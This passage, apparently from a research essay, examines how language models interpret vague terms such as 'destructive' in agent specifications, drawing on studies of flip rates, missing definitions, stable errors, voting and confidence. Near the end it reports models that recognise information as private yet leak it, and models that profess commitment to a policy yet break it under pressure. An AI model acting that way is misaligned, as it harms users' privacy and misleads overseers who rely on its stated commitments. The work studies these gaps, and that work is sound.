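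How much instability is human-like thus depends on whether a model's repeated runs resemble different speakers or the same one. If each run resembles a new speaker, as Engel and McAdams assumed when they ran each prompt 100 times, a human-like model would contradict itself half the time on an item that divides speakers evenly. If all the runs resemble one speaker, the model should contradict itself less than half as often.

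### A threshold on a scale of similarity

The psychologist James Hampton explains these results with a threshold. A person compares an item with her idea of a typical member of the category and says yes if the two are similar enough. How similar they must be varies somewhat from person to person and from day to day, so

P(yes) = Φ((similarity − threshold) / σ),

where σ measures how much the threshold varies and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

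Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, fitted this curve to 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items. For similarity he used ratings of typicality, on a scale up to 10, from a separate group of students, with a correction for the mix of items in each category. The fitted curve puts the average threshold at about 5.1 and σ at about 1.75. Suppose that, as pieces of furniture, a chair has a rating of 9.5 and bookends have 5.5:

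chair: Φ((9.5 − 5.1) / 1.75) = Φ(2.51) = 0.99

bookends: Φ((5.5 − 5.1) / 1.75) = Φ(0.23) = 0.59.

Suppose something about the question makes people stricter and raises the threshold by one point. The chair drops only to 0.97, but the bookends drop to 0.37, so the majority answer for the bookends changes from yes to no.

Typicality alone accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in how often people said yes. The fit was still good (a correlation of 0.85) for the 324 items that between 5 and 95 per cent of people accepted. But 36 items lay well off the curve. People accepted tomatoes as fruit more often than typicality predicts, and whales as fish less often, presumably because people know some botany and zoology. Similarity is therefore a good first approximation to how people apply everyday words, but a poorer one where they know a rule.

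The curve also has no point at which borderline cases begin. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) presents this as an advantage of the model, since any exact line between clear and borderline cases would be as hard to defend as one between tall and not tall.

### Whether a changed answer is a mistake

A man one metre tall is not tall, and adding a tenth of a millimetre to a man's height never seems to make him tall if he wasn't already. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that nobody is tall. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and their solutions to it imply different things about someone who changes her answer about bookends.

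*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) summarises two of the main theories of vagueness. According to the epistemic theory, which Timothy Williamson defends, vague words have exact boundaries that nobody knows. One of the two answers about bookends is then wrong, and the answer changed because the person doesn't know where the boundary is. According to supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed, a vague word has many acceptable exact boundaries, and a statement is true only if it holds under all of them. "Bookends are furniture" is then neither true nor false, and someone who says yes in May and no in June has used two acceptable boundaries and made no mistake about bookends.

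Both theories still rule out some combinations of answers. Suppose a speaker calls it destructive to overwrite a file that a script can rebuild in a minute, but not destructive to overwrite an otherwise identical file that nobody can rebuild. No boundary, known or unknown, fits both answers. If a model's instability reflects only vagueness, its answers about individual files should therefore change without implying that overwriting a file is more destructive when the file is easier to rebuild.

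### What the comparison with models requires

If a model's instability mirrors human vagueness, its answers should change mainly on the borderline cases that people disagree about. A new wording should also act like a change in threshold, making the model stricter or more lenient about every case without changing how it ranks them.

Earlier experiments support the first requirement. On moral dilemmas, for instance, rewording tended to change the verdicts that already varied between repeats. This is weak evidence about vagueness, because rounding errors and response biases also reverse close answers first. A model could meet this requirement even if it were unsure only about cases that people find clear. The second requirement is harder to meet by accident.

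### Whether models waver where people disagree

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides the best evidence that the instability mirrors the vagueness of human concepts. The researchers took one concept from each of 14 political science studies, such as "negative campaigning" or "moral rhetoric", and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models and the three researchers then independently decided whether each text fell under the concept, using the same written definition. These are judgments about whether a term covers a case, though the terms are technical and the instructions are long.

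Some concepts were much harder to code than others. On average, two coders agreed on about 99 per cent of texts for negative campaigning but only 53 per cent for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. To compare models with people, the researchers set aside one coder at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies where the coders agreed best, models matched the third coder on 89 per cent of texts when the other two agreed and on 66 per cent when they did not. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81 and 65 per cent.

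Those percentages do not by themselves show that the models' answers were unstable. A model that always gives the most popular human answer would match a randomly chosen person 95 per cent of the time on a text that 95 per cent of people classify alike, but only 60 per cent of the time on a text that divides them 60 to 40.

Two other results from the study are more informative. In the first group of studies, the chance that two randomly chosen models disagreed rose from 7.5 per cent on texts where all three coders agreed to 25 per cent on texts where they didn't. For most models, small changes to the prompt also altered the classification significantly more often on texts where the coders disagreed. The second result is close to the evidence needed for the comparison with vagueness, because it concerns how rewording affects a single model.

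Nakamura and colleagues also tested the explanation by rewriting one of the definitions with explicit rules for what to include and exclude. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 among the coders. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, though two older small models did worse with the longer instructions. The coders' improvement is hard to interpret because they had written the new definition and had already read the texts. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that an unclear rule had caused some of the earlier disagreement.

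A study of emotions found a much weaker match. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label 2,000 Reddit comments with any of 28 categories, such as "annoyance" or "relief", 40 times per comment. The entropy of each model's labels had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of labels given by three to five people. A small model trained on people's labels for this material reached 0.47. On comments where every annotator had agreed, the four models without this training also departed much further from people's labels than the trained model did.

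The low correlation could have several causes besides a real mismatch. Three to five annotators are too few to estimate reliably how much people in general disagree. The models were also allowed to choose several emotions at once, so a model that answered "anger, annoyance" all 40 times would have high entropy without ever changing its answer. Still, the result is another reason not to treat one model's repeated runs as an estimate of human disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues found that repeated runs signalled ambiguity better for some models than for others. Disagreement among several models may be a better guide, but it gives the developer more information about the word than about her own agent.

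Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for the scale of similarity inside more than 40 models, using 1,049 items from classic experiments, including those of McCloskey and Glucksberg. The models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, formed clusters that matched human categories fairly well. But the closeness of an item's embedding to its category's embedding correlated only weakly with how typical people thought the item was, with most correlations below 0.2. If a model ranked items by this closeness when it answered questions, its borderline cases would differ from people's.

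That assumption is doubtful, because most of these correlations come from the embeddings at a model's input, before the model has combined the words of a question. An answer about bookends also depends on all the later layers. Shani and colleagues could not test closed models, whose makers don't release embeddings. The nearest comparison for answers is the insurance experiment, where GPT-4's probabilities tracked human opinion much better than the embeddings did.

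### Changes that do not affect people the same way

People's answers also depend on how a researcher asks, so a fair comparison has to change the question for both people and models and see whether their answers change in the same way. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, with 3,000 tweets and the terms "offensive language" and "hate speech".

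The study kept the definitions and basic instructions constant and varied the task design. Seven models judged the two terms together or separately, one tweet at a time or in groups of six, and with or without a confidence score. The models were consistent across three runs of the same design (median kappa 0.91) but less so across the twelve designs (0.76). Their agreement with the human majority was lower still, at 0.54.

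The researchers compared this with 44,900 earlier human ratings of the same tweets, collected with five versions of the task. Across those versions, the share of tweets that people called offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. For the models, it was 4.6 points across the six designs that did not ask for confidence, 1.4 times as much. For hate speech, the standard deviation was 5.1 points for the models and 2.7 for people, a ratio of 1.9. These ratios are approximate because the people and the models were not given identical sets of versions.

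The direction of the changes is harder to explain by a shared cause. Asking about both terms together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points and raised the models' share by 2.7. Presenting tweets in groups of six raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. Reiter and colleagues describe these changes as movements of a threshold, and they could be, but grouping the tweets added nothing that would justify a stricter or looser reading of "hate speech". Perhaps the term's vagueness allows the answers to change, and features of the particular model determine the direction.

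Pretests on people are therefore a poor substitute for testing the agent. A developer might find that her colleagues apply "destructive" more strictly when a questionnaire also asks about "reversible", but the same addition could make her agent more lenient.

### Changes where nothing is vague

Models also change their answers when the category has an exact boundary. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven open models whether a word or number belonged to a short list given in the question, a task that requires no world knowledge and has no borderline cases. The researchers ran more than 60 million prompts with greedy decoding, covering every order of the listed elements and thousands of wordings, some in English and some in Python code.

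The vagueness of concepts can't explain why models give unstable answers about whether a listed set contains a given word. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that the set "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" does not contain "East", but got the question wrong when "Spades" came before "Clubs". Different models also failed on different wordings, and some did better when the list came first, others when the element did.

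Such errors were rare. Accuracy ranged from 94.7 per cent for the smallest model to 99.9 per cent for the best, and averaged 98.6. Two wordings can produce different answers only if at least one answer is wrong, so at the average error rate of 1.4 per cent they would differ on at most 2.8 per cent of questions. GPT-4's verdicts on insurance claims differed between wordings 31 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the insurance questions included double negatives and long definitions. Still, it suggests that most of the instability on legal terms has some cause beyond a basic inability to answer the same question consistently.

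Five of the seven models were more likely to wrongly accept a word missing from the list if it was related to the listed words, as "Diamonds" is to the other three suits, than if it was unrelated. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly accepted related words 1.5 per cent of the time and unrelated words 0.6 per cent of the time. Similarity affected the answers, although the list alone should have settled them. If a specification defined destructive actions as "deleting, dropping or truncating", an agent might occasionally count overwriting as well because it resembles the listed actions. Hergert and colleagues did not test definitions of that kind.

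### When a steady answer hides a borderline case

If unstable answers sometimes indicate a borderline case, making the answers more stable, for example by having the model reason first, can make borderline cases harder to detect.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one without the discussion through which people would normally choose. Part of the problem, which they call the loss of residuals, is that when a model forces a borderline case into a definite category, the reader no longer learns that it was borderline. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case because some passages refer to such acts, but the district would not have learned this from a yes or no answer.

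Their term covers both vagueness and ambiguity in the narrower sense, where a word has several distinct meanings. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and each has vague boundaries. "Destructive" may be similar. It could mean that the old contents disappear or that somebody suffers a lasting loss, and the cached file fits the first meaning far better.

The dispute has practical consequences for specifications. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested a panel of models on principles from Anthropic's constitution. For the principle about what benefits humanity, the models disagreed on 85 per cent of scenarios, and the paper proposes rewriting such rules, or constraining how models interpret them, until the models agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the disagreement as evidence that reasonable people could read the principle differently.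 They argue that unanimous verdicts might have been worse, because nobody would have noticed that the models had chosen one reading over another.

This objection is stronger for a public rule than for the developer's page of instructions. Her agent must either overwrite the file or stop and ask, so it needs some interpretation of the instructions, and she is entitled to choose one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick an interpretation to be useful. But she can only choose if she knows that the case is open to interpretation, and she can't learn that from a flip rate of zero. Offering "borderline" as a third answer may help, though a model can also be biased toward or against that option.

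### Tests that could separate vagueness from noise

An ordered series of cases would test the comparison more directly than random borderline cases. The developer could describe the same overwriting each time and change only how long the file takes to rebuild. Nearly everyone would put the cases in the same order, even if they disagreed about where destruction begins. The table shows invented results for two agents, each with two wordings and 20 runs per case.

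| Time to rebuild the file | Agent 1, wording A | Agent 1, wording B | Agent 2, wording A | Agent 2, wording B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 0 yes | 0 yes | 3 yes | 9 yes |
| Ten minutes | 4 yes | 1 yes | 12 yes | 4 yes |
| One day | 12 yes | 6 yes | 5 yes | 14 yes |
| One month | 18 yes | 14 yes | 18 yes | 8 yes |
| Impossible to rebuild | 20 yes | 20 yes | 13 yes | 18 yes |

Agent 1 behaves as Hampton's model predicts. Its share of yes answers rises steadily with the rebuilding time, and wording B makes it stricter throughout. When the shares in the three middle rows are converted to positions on the normal curve, wording B lowers each one by about 0.8, so a single shift of the threshold accounts for the whole effect of the wording. Agent 2 changes its answers at least as much, but no threshold fits them, because it often calls a smaller loss destructive but not a larger one.

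A steady shift could also come from a bias toward the word "no", so the developer would need to run the series again with the opposite question, "Is it non-destructive?"

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, have worked out a score for data of this kind. They ask each rater whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits the case, and average the first answer with the reverse of the second. The result x is 1 if the rater thinks the policy permits the case, 0 if she thinks it prohibits it, and 0.5 if she gives the same answer to both questions. With x̄ as the average over all raters, the disagreement on the case is

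d = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

which runs from 0 to 1. It divides exactly into a part from raters who are undecided themselves and a part from differences between raters.

The developer could use wordings in place of raters. Suppose four wordings of the pair "destructive" and "non-destructive" give the cached file values of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, where 1 means destructive. The average is 0.625, so d is 0.94. The undecided third wording contributes 0.25 of this, and differences between wordings contribute the other 0.69. However, she should distinguish between the two ways an agent can produce a 0.5. An agent that answers no to both questions may be treating the case as borderline, whereas one that answers yes to both has contradicted itself.

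Dong and colleagues designed the score to compare policies, and it depends on the choice of cases and raters. Scores from simulated raters correlated substantially with scores from human raters, but the team checked this only for university rules about speech.

She could also measure how much the agent's answers change when nothing is vague. She would write a version of the instruction that lists every forbidden command, then ask about commands that are plainly on or off the list, using the same question formats and number of runs. This would give her a noise level to compare with the results for "destructive". As a further check, she could define "destructive" more clearly with a rule about rebuilding time. If vagueness causes the instability, the rule should steady the answers in the cases it settles, as the rewritten definition did for most of Nakamura and colleagues' newer models. Instability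 caused by the order of the options should remain.

Only human answers to the same series can show whether a model's boundary is as blurred as people's. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) measured how Claude Haiku turns ten vague words of degree, including "slightly" and "somewhat", into numbers, and found that the model treated some of them as nearly the same. The researcher chose the order of the ten words, and until people complete the same task, nobody can tell whether English speakers distinguish the words that the model merged.

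## Stable answers that are wrong

Nobody can say whether an agent is wrong about a borderline case unless a document settles it by defining the terms. Suppose the company's instructions define a "destructive action", on a separate page, as any action that changes a file outside the task's own folder, even if someone could restore the file. The cached file is in a shared folder, so overwriting it is destructive under this definition. An agent that receives the rule without the definition may answer that overwriting the file is not destructive, because a script can rebuild it. If the agent gives this answer under every wording and on every run, it is wrong every time, but its flip rate is zero, so no measure of instability will detect the error.

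Real specifications also give familiar words special senses. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a "guideline" is an instruction that context alone can override, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses "broadly safe" to mean not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. A model that took "safe" to mean "unlikely to hurt anyone" could misread the term the same way every time.

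### Questions that depend on a definition

In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested how models answer when a source redefines a word and the model has not seen the definition. Their multiple-choice questions drew on invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, real commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange. A model drafted the questions and answer keys. GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-astra and two versions of DeepSeek Flash answered with and without the definitions, though not every model answered every set.

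One contract limits "Trademarks" to the names listed in an attachment, Exhibit A. Another clause requires a distributor to report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The question is whether the distributor must report the use of a confusingly similar name that is not in Exhibit A. According to the answer key, the duty covers only the listed names. GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly only when it was given the definition. The only sign in the reporting clause that the term is defined elsewhere is the capital T, which would prompt a lawyer to look for the definition.

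A model can easily miss such a definition in practice, because many systems search a long document and give the model only a few passages from it. The three search methods that Wu and Xiao tested on the contracts retrieved the relevant definition only 29 to 44 per cent of the time.

The GPT models usually applied a definition they were given. On 1,244 questions written by people, in which the prompt gave a word a new meaning, GPT-5.6-terra followed the new meaning 95.0 per cent of the time and GPT-6-astra 99.8 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it only 63.0 per cent of the time.

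The invented vocabularies give the clearest evidence about missing definitions, because Wu and Xiao decided what each term meant before generating any text. The terms included common words with new meanings, made-up words, and common words in their usual sense. The table shows how often two models erred without the definitions. Its last two columns show what happened to DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors when it answered the same questions ten more times.

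| Kind of word | GPT-6-astra: errors | DeepSeek: errors | DeepSeek: errors repeated in all ten samples | DeepSeek: errors left by a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined common words | 36.5% | 44.2% | 44% | 65% |
| Invented words | 12.7% | 25.3% | 30% | 58% |
| Words in their usual sense | 4.2% | 14.8% | 33% | 43% |

The error rates come from 456 questions and the last two columns from a larger set of 761. The bottom row is the least certain because GPT-6-astra made only 6 errors there and DeepSeek made 21.

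The results fit the simple explanation that a model falls back on a word's familiar sense when the word has one. Rarity can't explain the pattern, because the invented words are the rarest and caused fewer errors than the redefined ones.

### Why voting leaves most of the errors

DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of the 761 questions wrong under greedy decoding. Wu and Xiao then drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. On 93 of the 229 questions, or 41 per cent, all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer. A majority vote over the ten samples was wrong on 142 of the 229, or 62 per cent, because voting cannot correct an error that a model makes in most of its runs.

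Even these figures may overstate the benefit of voting. On 61 of the 229 questions, all ten samples gave the correct answer, and these 61 make up most of the 87 errors that the vote corrected. Random sampling can hardly explain this. If greedy decoding picks the most probable letter, any other letter has a probability of at most one half, so ten draws would all produce that letter less than once in a thousand questions. Something besides the temperature probably differed between the two sets of runs, such as the prompt, the software or hidden reasoning.

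Reasoning may make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five sets of exam questions with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on graduate-level science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65 to 77 per cent. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting was about as useful overall. Reasoning may not bring that gain in accuracy when a definition is missing, since a model cannot work out from a reporting clause what Exhibit A lists.

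Asking a second model is of limited help, because it may fail on the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash also erred on 78 per cent of the invented-vocabulary questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with 29 per cent if their errors had been independent. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found far less overlap on trivia and science questions. When Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 per cent of the time. This count is stricter, because the second model had to repeat the same error in every sample. The kind of question probably matters too, because two models may lack different facts, whereas both lack the missing definition of an invented word.

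### Why confidence gives little warning

If models showed uncertainty about the words they misinterpret, a developer could look up definitions only for those words. Wu and Xiao tested whether disagreement among the ten samples, or low stated confidence, predicted DeepSeek's errors. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. A perfect warning signal has an AUROC of 1, and one no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

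For example, suppose the warning score is the number of samples out of ten that differ from the answer. Two wrong answers have scores of 0 and 3, and two correct answers have scores of 0 and 1. There are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one. The wrong answer has the higher score in two pairs, the same score in one and the lower score in one, so the AUROC is 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63. The wrong answer with a score of 0 is a stable error, and it cannot score higher than a correct answer.

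On redefined common words, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.56 and stated confidence had one of 0.46, neither statistically distinguishable from chance. Both signals did somewhat better on the other two kinds of word, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72.

Stated confidence can be a good guide to correctness on other tasks. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Agreement with three further samples was a weaker signal, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. All three samples repeated the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A model that half remembers a fact may have a reason to hesitate, as a person would, but one that has not seen Exhibit A has no such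 reason, because it knows what a trademark usually is.

Results from Jev, a model that reports its own confidence, support this explanation. Wu and Xiao tested how well Jev's confidence predicted its errors on contract questions. The AUROC was 0.64 without definitions and 0.87 with short explanations drafted from the contracts. The explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

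Stable errors may also make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models and found that unstable errors were much rarer in the larger ones, while stable errors were about as common or slightly more so. An error-detection method based on disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B's unstable errors on science questions and 0.46 on its stable ones.

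### What repaired the errors

Wu and Xiao gave DeepSeek V4 Flash three kinds of explanation for the terms in the invented vocabularies: the source's own definition, a short gloss that a model had drafted from the source, and an explanation DeepSeek wrote itself, knowing the general subject but without seeing the source.

| Text added to the question | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Correct answers made wrong |
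|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| Source definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Gloss drafted from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| The model's own gloss | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

The model's own explanation of a word hurt its answers almost as much as it helped them. So asking an agent to explain "destructive" before it answers is no substitute for showing it the page with the definition.

Part of the improvement may come from matching words. On 456 of the questions, choosing the option that shared the most words with the drafted gloss would have given the keyed answer 69 per cent of the time. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where none of the three texts gave such a clue. On these, the source definition still raised accuracy from 61.7 to 91.1 per cent, while the model's own gloss lowered it to 54.4 per cent.

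Definitions helped much less with real contracts. On 1,500 contract questions, they raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent. With them, the model corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Some definitions depend on other parts of the contract, and in one case the answer was in a redacted exhibit. Faulty questions and incomplete extracts may explain other failures. On a separate set of 671 questions built around the definitions, the original contract wording raised accuracy from 77.2 to 98.2 per cent, so the benefit depends heavily on what the questions ask.

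Text after a definition can also weaken it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as another, using 870 pairs such as "letter" and "mouse". The instruction alone raised the average probability of the substituted word from 0 to 59 per cent, so that "letter" could complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". But after one ordinary sentence about a mouse, the model went back to preferring "mouse". A sentence that used the redefined word in its normal sense weakened the instruction without reversing it. Swapping unrelated words is stranger than narrowing the meaning of "destructive", and newer models may follow a definition more reliably. Still, an agent's prompt can fill up with logs and messages that use "destructive" in its ordinary sense, so a definition at the top may not keep its full effect.

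### How far to trust the answer keys

A repeated answer that differs from the key is an error only if the key is right. Wu and Xiao had two models check 20 questions from each source. Both models supported the key on 18 questions about the invented vocabularies and 13 about contracts, but on only 5 about the exchange and 3 about Reddit. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 of these questions, mostly chosen because the two models had disagreed, and judged 14 to be invalid or to lack enough support in the source. Removing those 14 left the count of repeated errors at 93 of 229, but nobody has checked most of the other keys. Even the trademark example is disputable, because a lawyer could argue that using a confusingly similar name is an unauthorised use of a listed trademark.

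The main findings about voting and confidence come from the invented vocabularies, which are much less exposed to this problem. However, those findings concern only one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Wu and Xiao also tested stability by repeating a prompt, so rewording the question might eliminate some of the 93 errors. The models could not search the source or ask for clarification, whereas a coding agent can often open the page that contains the definition.

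Wu and Xiao designed the questions to expose errors caused by missing definitions, so the error rates don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. On two public contract benchmarks, adding definitions changed the scores by at most 1.1 points.

### Choosing cases that reveal the reading

A model can pass a stability test while reading a term in a way its author never intended. Suppose the developer tests whether her agent can tell which of 20 file operations are destructive, presenting each in several wordings. The ordinary sense of "destructive" and her own agree on 18 of the 20. Both senses include deleting a customer database outside the task's folder, for example, and exclude listing a folder's contents. An agent that consistently uses the ordinary sense will have a flip rate of zero and be right 90 per cent of the time.

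Only the other two operations show which sense the agent uses. One might be overwriting a recoverable file in a shared folder, which is destructive only under her definition. The other might be erasing the only copy of a file in the task's own folder, which is destructive only in the ordinary sense. She can work out the correct answers from her definition, without a survey, if it is clear which folder belongs to the task.

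With an answer key, a small model can help a reader choose which cases to examine first. Wu and Xiao scored each contract question by how little probability Qwen2.5-7B gave to the keyed answer when the definition was left out. Of five groups ordered by score, the top two contained 23 per cent of the questions and an estimated 66 per cent of GPT-5.6-terra's errors. Hard questions about words in their usual sense also score high, so a high score alone does not show that a model has misread a term.

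Choosing the most consistent model is not a reliable way to avoid errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply a concept across related prompts. In a medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that most of its essay graders were reliable after a single run, but their scores were too harsh or too lenient in ways specific to each model. Averaging more runs made the scores more precise but did not remove the bias.

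Cases where the two senses differ are especially important when a company trains a specification into a model, because the prompt may then omit the definition and the model can apply it only if it learned the special sense in training. Wu and Xiao did not test models trained on the documents in question, so their error rates cannot show how well Claude has learned what Anthropic means by "broadly safe". Testing this would require cases in which an action hurts nobody but undermines human oversight, or hurts someone without undermining oversight.

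## From answers about a word to conduct under a specification

The developer ultimately wants to know whether her agent will stop and ask before it overwrites the cached file. She can ask it whether "destructive" covers overwriting the file, to get its stated reading. She can show it a log of another agent overwriting such a file and ask whether that agent broke the rule, to get its grading. Or she can put the rule in the agent's own instructions, give it a task involving the file in a test environment, and record its conduct.

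Stated readings are the cheapest of these to collect, so it is tempting to infer conduct from them. Written out in full, the inference has six premises:

1. When the developer asks, the agent says that "destructive" covers overwriting the cached file.
2. It would say the same under any other wording.
3. It applies the word in the same way when it grades or acts as when it answers questions.
4. In the middle of a task, it notices that the rule applies to what it is about to do.
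5. Its judgment that the rule applies determines what it does.
6. No other instruction outweighs the rule.

A single question tests only the first premise. If the other five each held 90 per cent of the time, independently, all five would hold at once only 59 per cent of the time. The agent might still stop for another reason, such as general caution, but then its reading of the word would not explain why it stopped.

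### The prediction ceiling

Suppose a predictor knows the term, the case and how the model answers every possible wording, but not which wording someone will use. If a share p of the wordings gives yes, the best strategy is always to predict the more common verdict, which is right

max(p, 1 − p)

of the time. This is the prediction ceiling for that case, and the ceiling for a set of cases is the average.

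The 138 insurance claims that *Prompting from the bench* put to GPT-4 in nine wordings allow a rough calculation.

| Wordings giving the more common verdict | Items | Verdicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 of 9 | 9 | 54 |
| 7 of 9 | 57 | 399 |
| 8 of 9 | 63 | 504 |
| 9 of 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 138 | 1,022 of 1,242 |

The ceiling is 1,022 / 1,242, or about 82 per cent. For the instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters, it is 885 / 1,242, or 71 per cent.

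These figures assume that all nine wordings are equally likely. Real users seldom ask whether someone disagrees that John is not covered, so the ceiling for ordinary questions is probably higher. But the 82 per cent is somewhat too high as an estimate for wordings outside the nine, because the calculation picks the more common verdict from the same nine answers that it then predicts. By this method, a model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would appear to have a ceiling of 64 per cent, when the true ceiling is 50 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the model always gives its more probable answer, and random sampling would lower the ceiling further.

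A model's verdict is much easier to predict when the wording of the question is known. Across all fifteen models in the experiment, the plain yes/no question produced the model's more common verdict 91 per cent of the time, while "do you disagree that John is covered?" produced it 39 per cent of the time. Someone who knew that the question would contain "disagree" would therefore do better to predict the opposite of the usual verdict. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a predictor with the exact prompt can run the model on it and reach 100 per cent accuracy.

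With random sampling, the best possible accuracy for a known wording is the probability of its more likely answer. The four invented wordings about the cached file used earlier had yes probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. A predictor who doesn't know the wording can be right at most 60 per cent of the time, and one who does can be right at most (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 75 per cent.

While it works, though, the agent receives the developer's instructions, a task, and whatever logs and messages accumulate, but no question about the word. The developer controls the instructions and can include them in her tests, but she can only guess at the rest.

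### From defining a term to grading with it

Judge Newsom preferred to ask chatbots for definitions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that defines a concept correctly can also use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then judged whether examples fell under the concepts they had defined correctly, and they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. Newer models probably do better on such textbook concepts, but a correct definition is still weak evidence of how a model will classify a case.

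*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* asked ten somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce examples and non-examples of concepts and then judge whether each one fit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with their own earlier answers averaged 0.89 for examples and 0.67 for non-examples. If models tend to approve whatever they are shown, that could account for part of the difference.

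Developers often use a model to grade conduct under a specification, and the grader may read a rule more literally than its writers intended. For each of three companies, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the company's published rules, its model's responses, and its own model's verdicts on whether those responses followed the rules. The verdict was favourable for 82 per cent of Anthropic's responses, 76 per cent of OpenAI's and 64 per cent of Google's. The researchers chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad responses, so these are not rates for everyday use.

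Under one OpenAI rule, the assistant should respond to an emergency by acknowledging its lack of expertise and giving only generic advice. Several models instead explained how to perform CPR, and the graders marked them as breaking the rule, although CPR would help prevent the harm the rule was about. The models had only the user's prompt, not the text of the rule that the graders had. A developer who predicted conduct from the grading would have expected the models to withhold the CPR instructions.

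Training can bring the two roles closer together. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) reports a correlation between what a model tends to produce and what it approves of that is up to 27 points higher than under the best earlier method. The correlation need not be perfect even in a consistent model, since a model can approve of several responses and still prefer one of them. For example, an agent that never overwrites files may judge overwriting harmless and simply favour another approach.

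### Whether the judgment governs the action

Researchers have known for some time that models can recognise a standard and then fail to meet it. *Privacy in Action* (2025) traces this finding through factual questions, politics, ethics and privacy. In the privacy case, models identified information as private and leaked it anyway. None of the experiments below asked a model whether a vague word covered a case and then tested how it acted on that case, so they are relevant to the developer's question only by analogy.

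A model's general promise to follow a policy is a poor predictor of whether it will. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), versions of GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek expressed strong commitment to a policy in every run, but under pressure they broke it in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs. Because the stated commitment never varied, it could not be used to predict which runs would break the policy.

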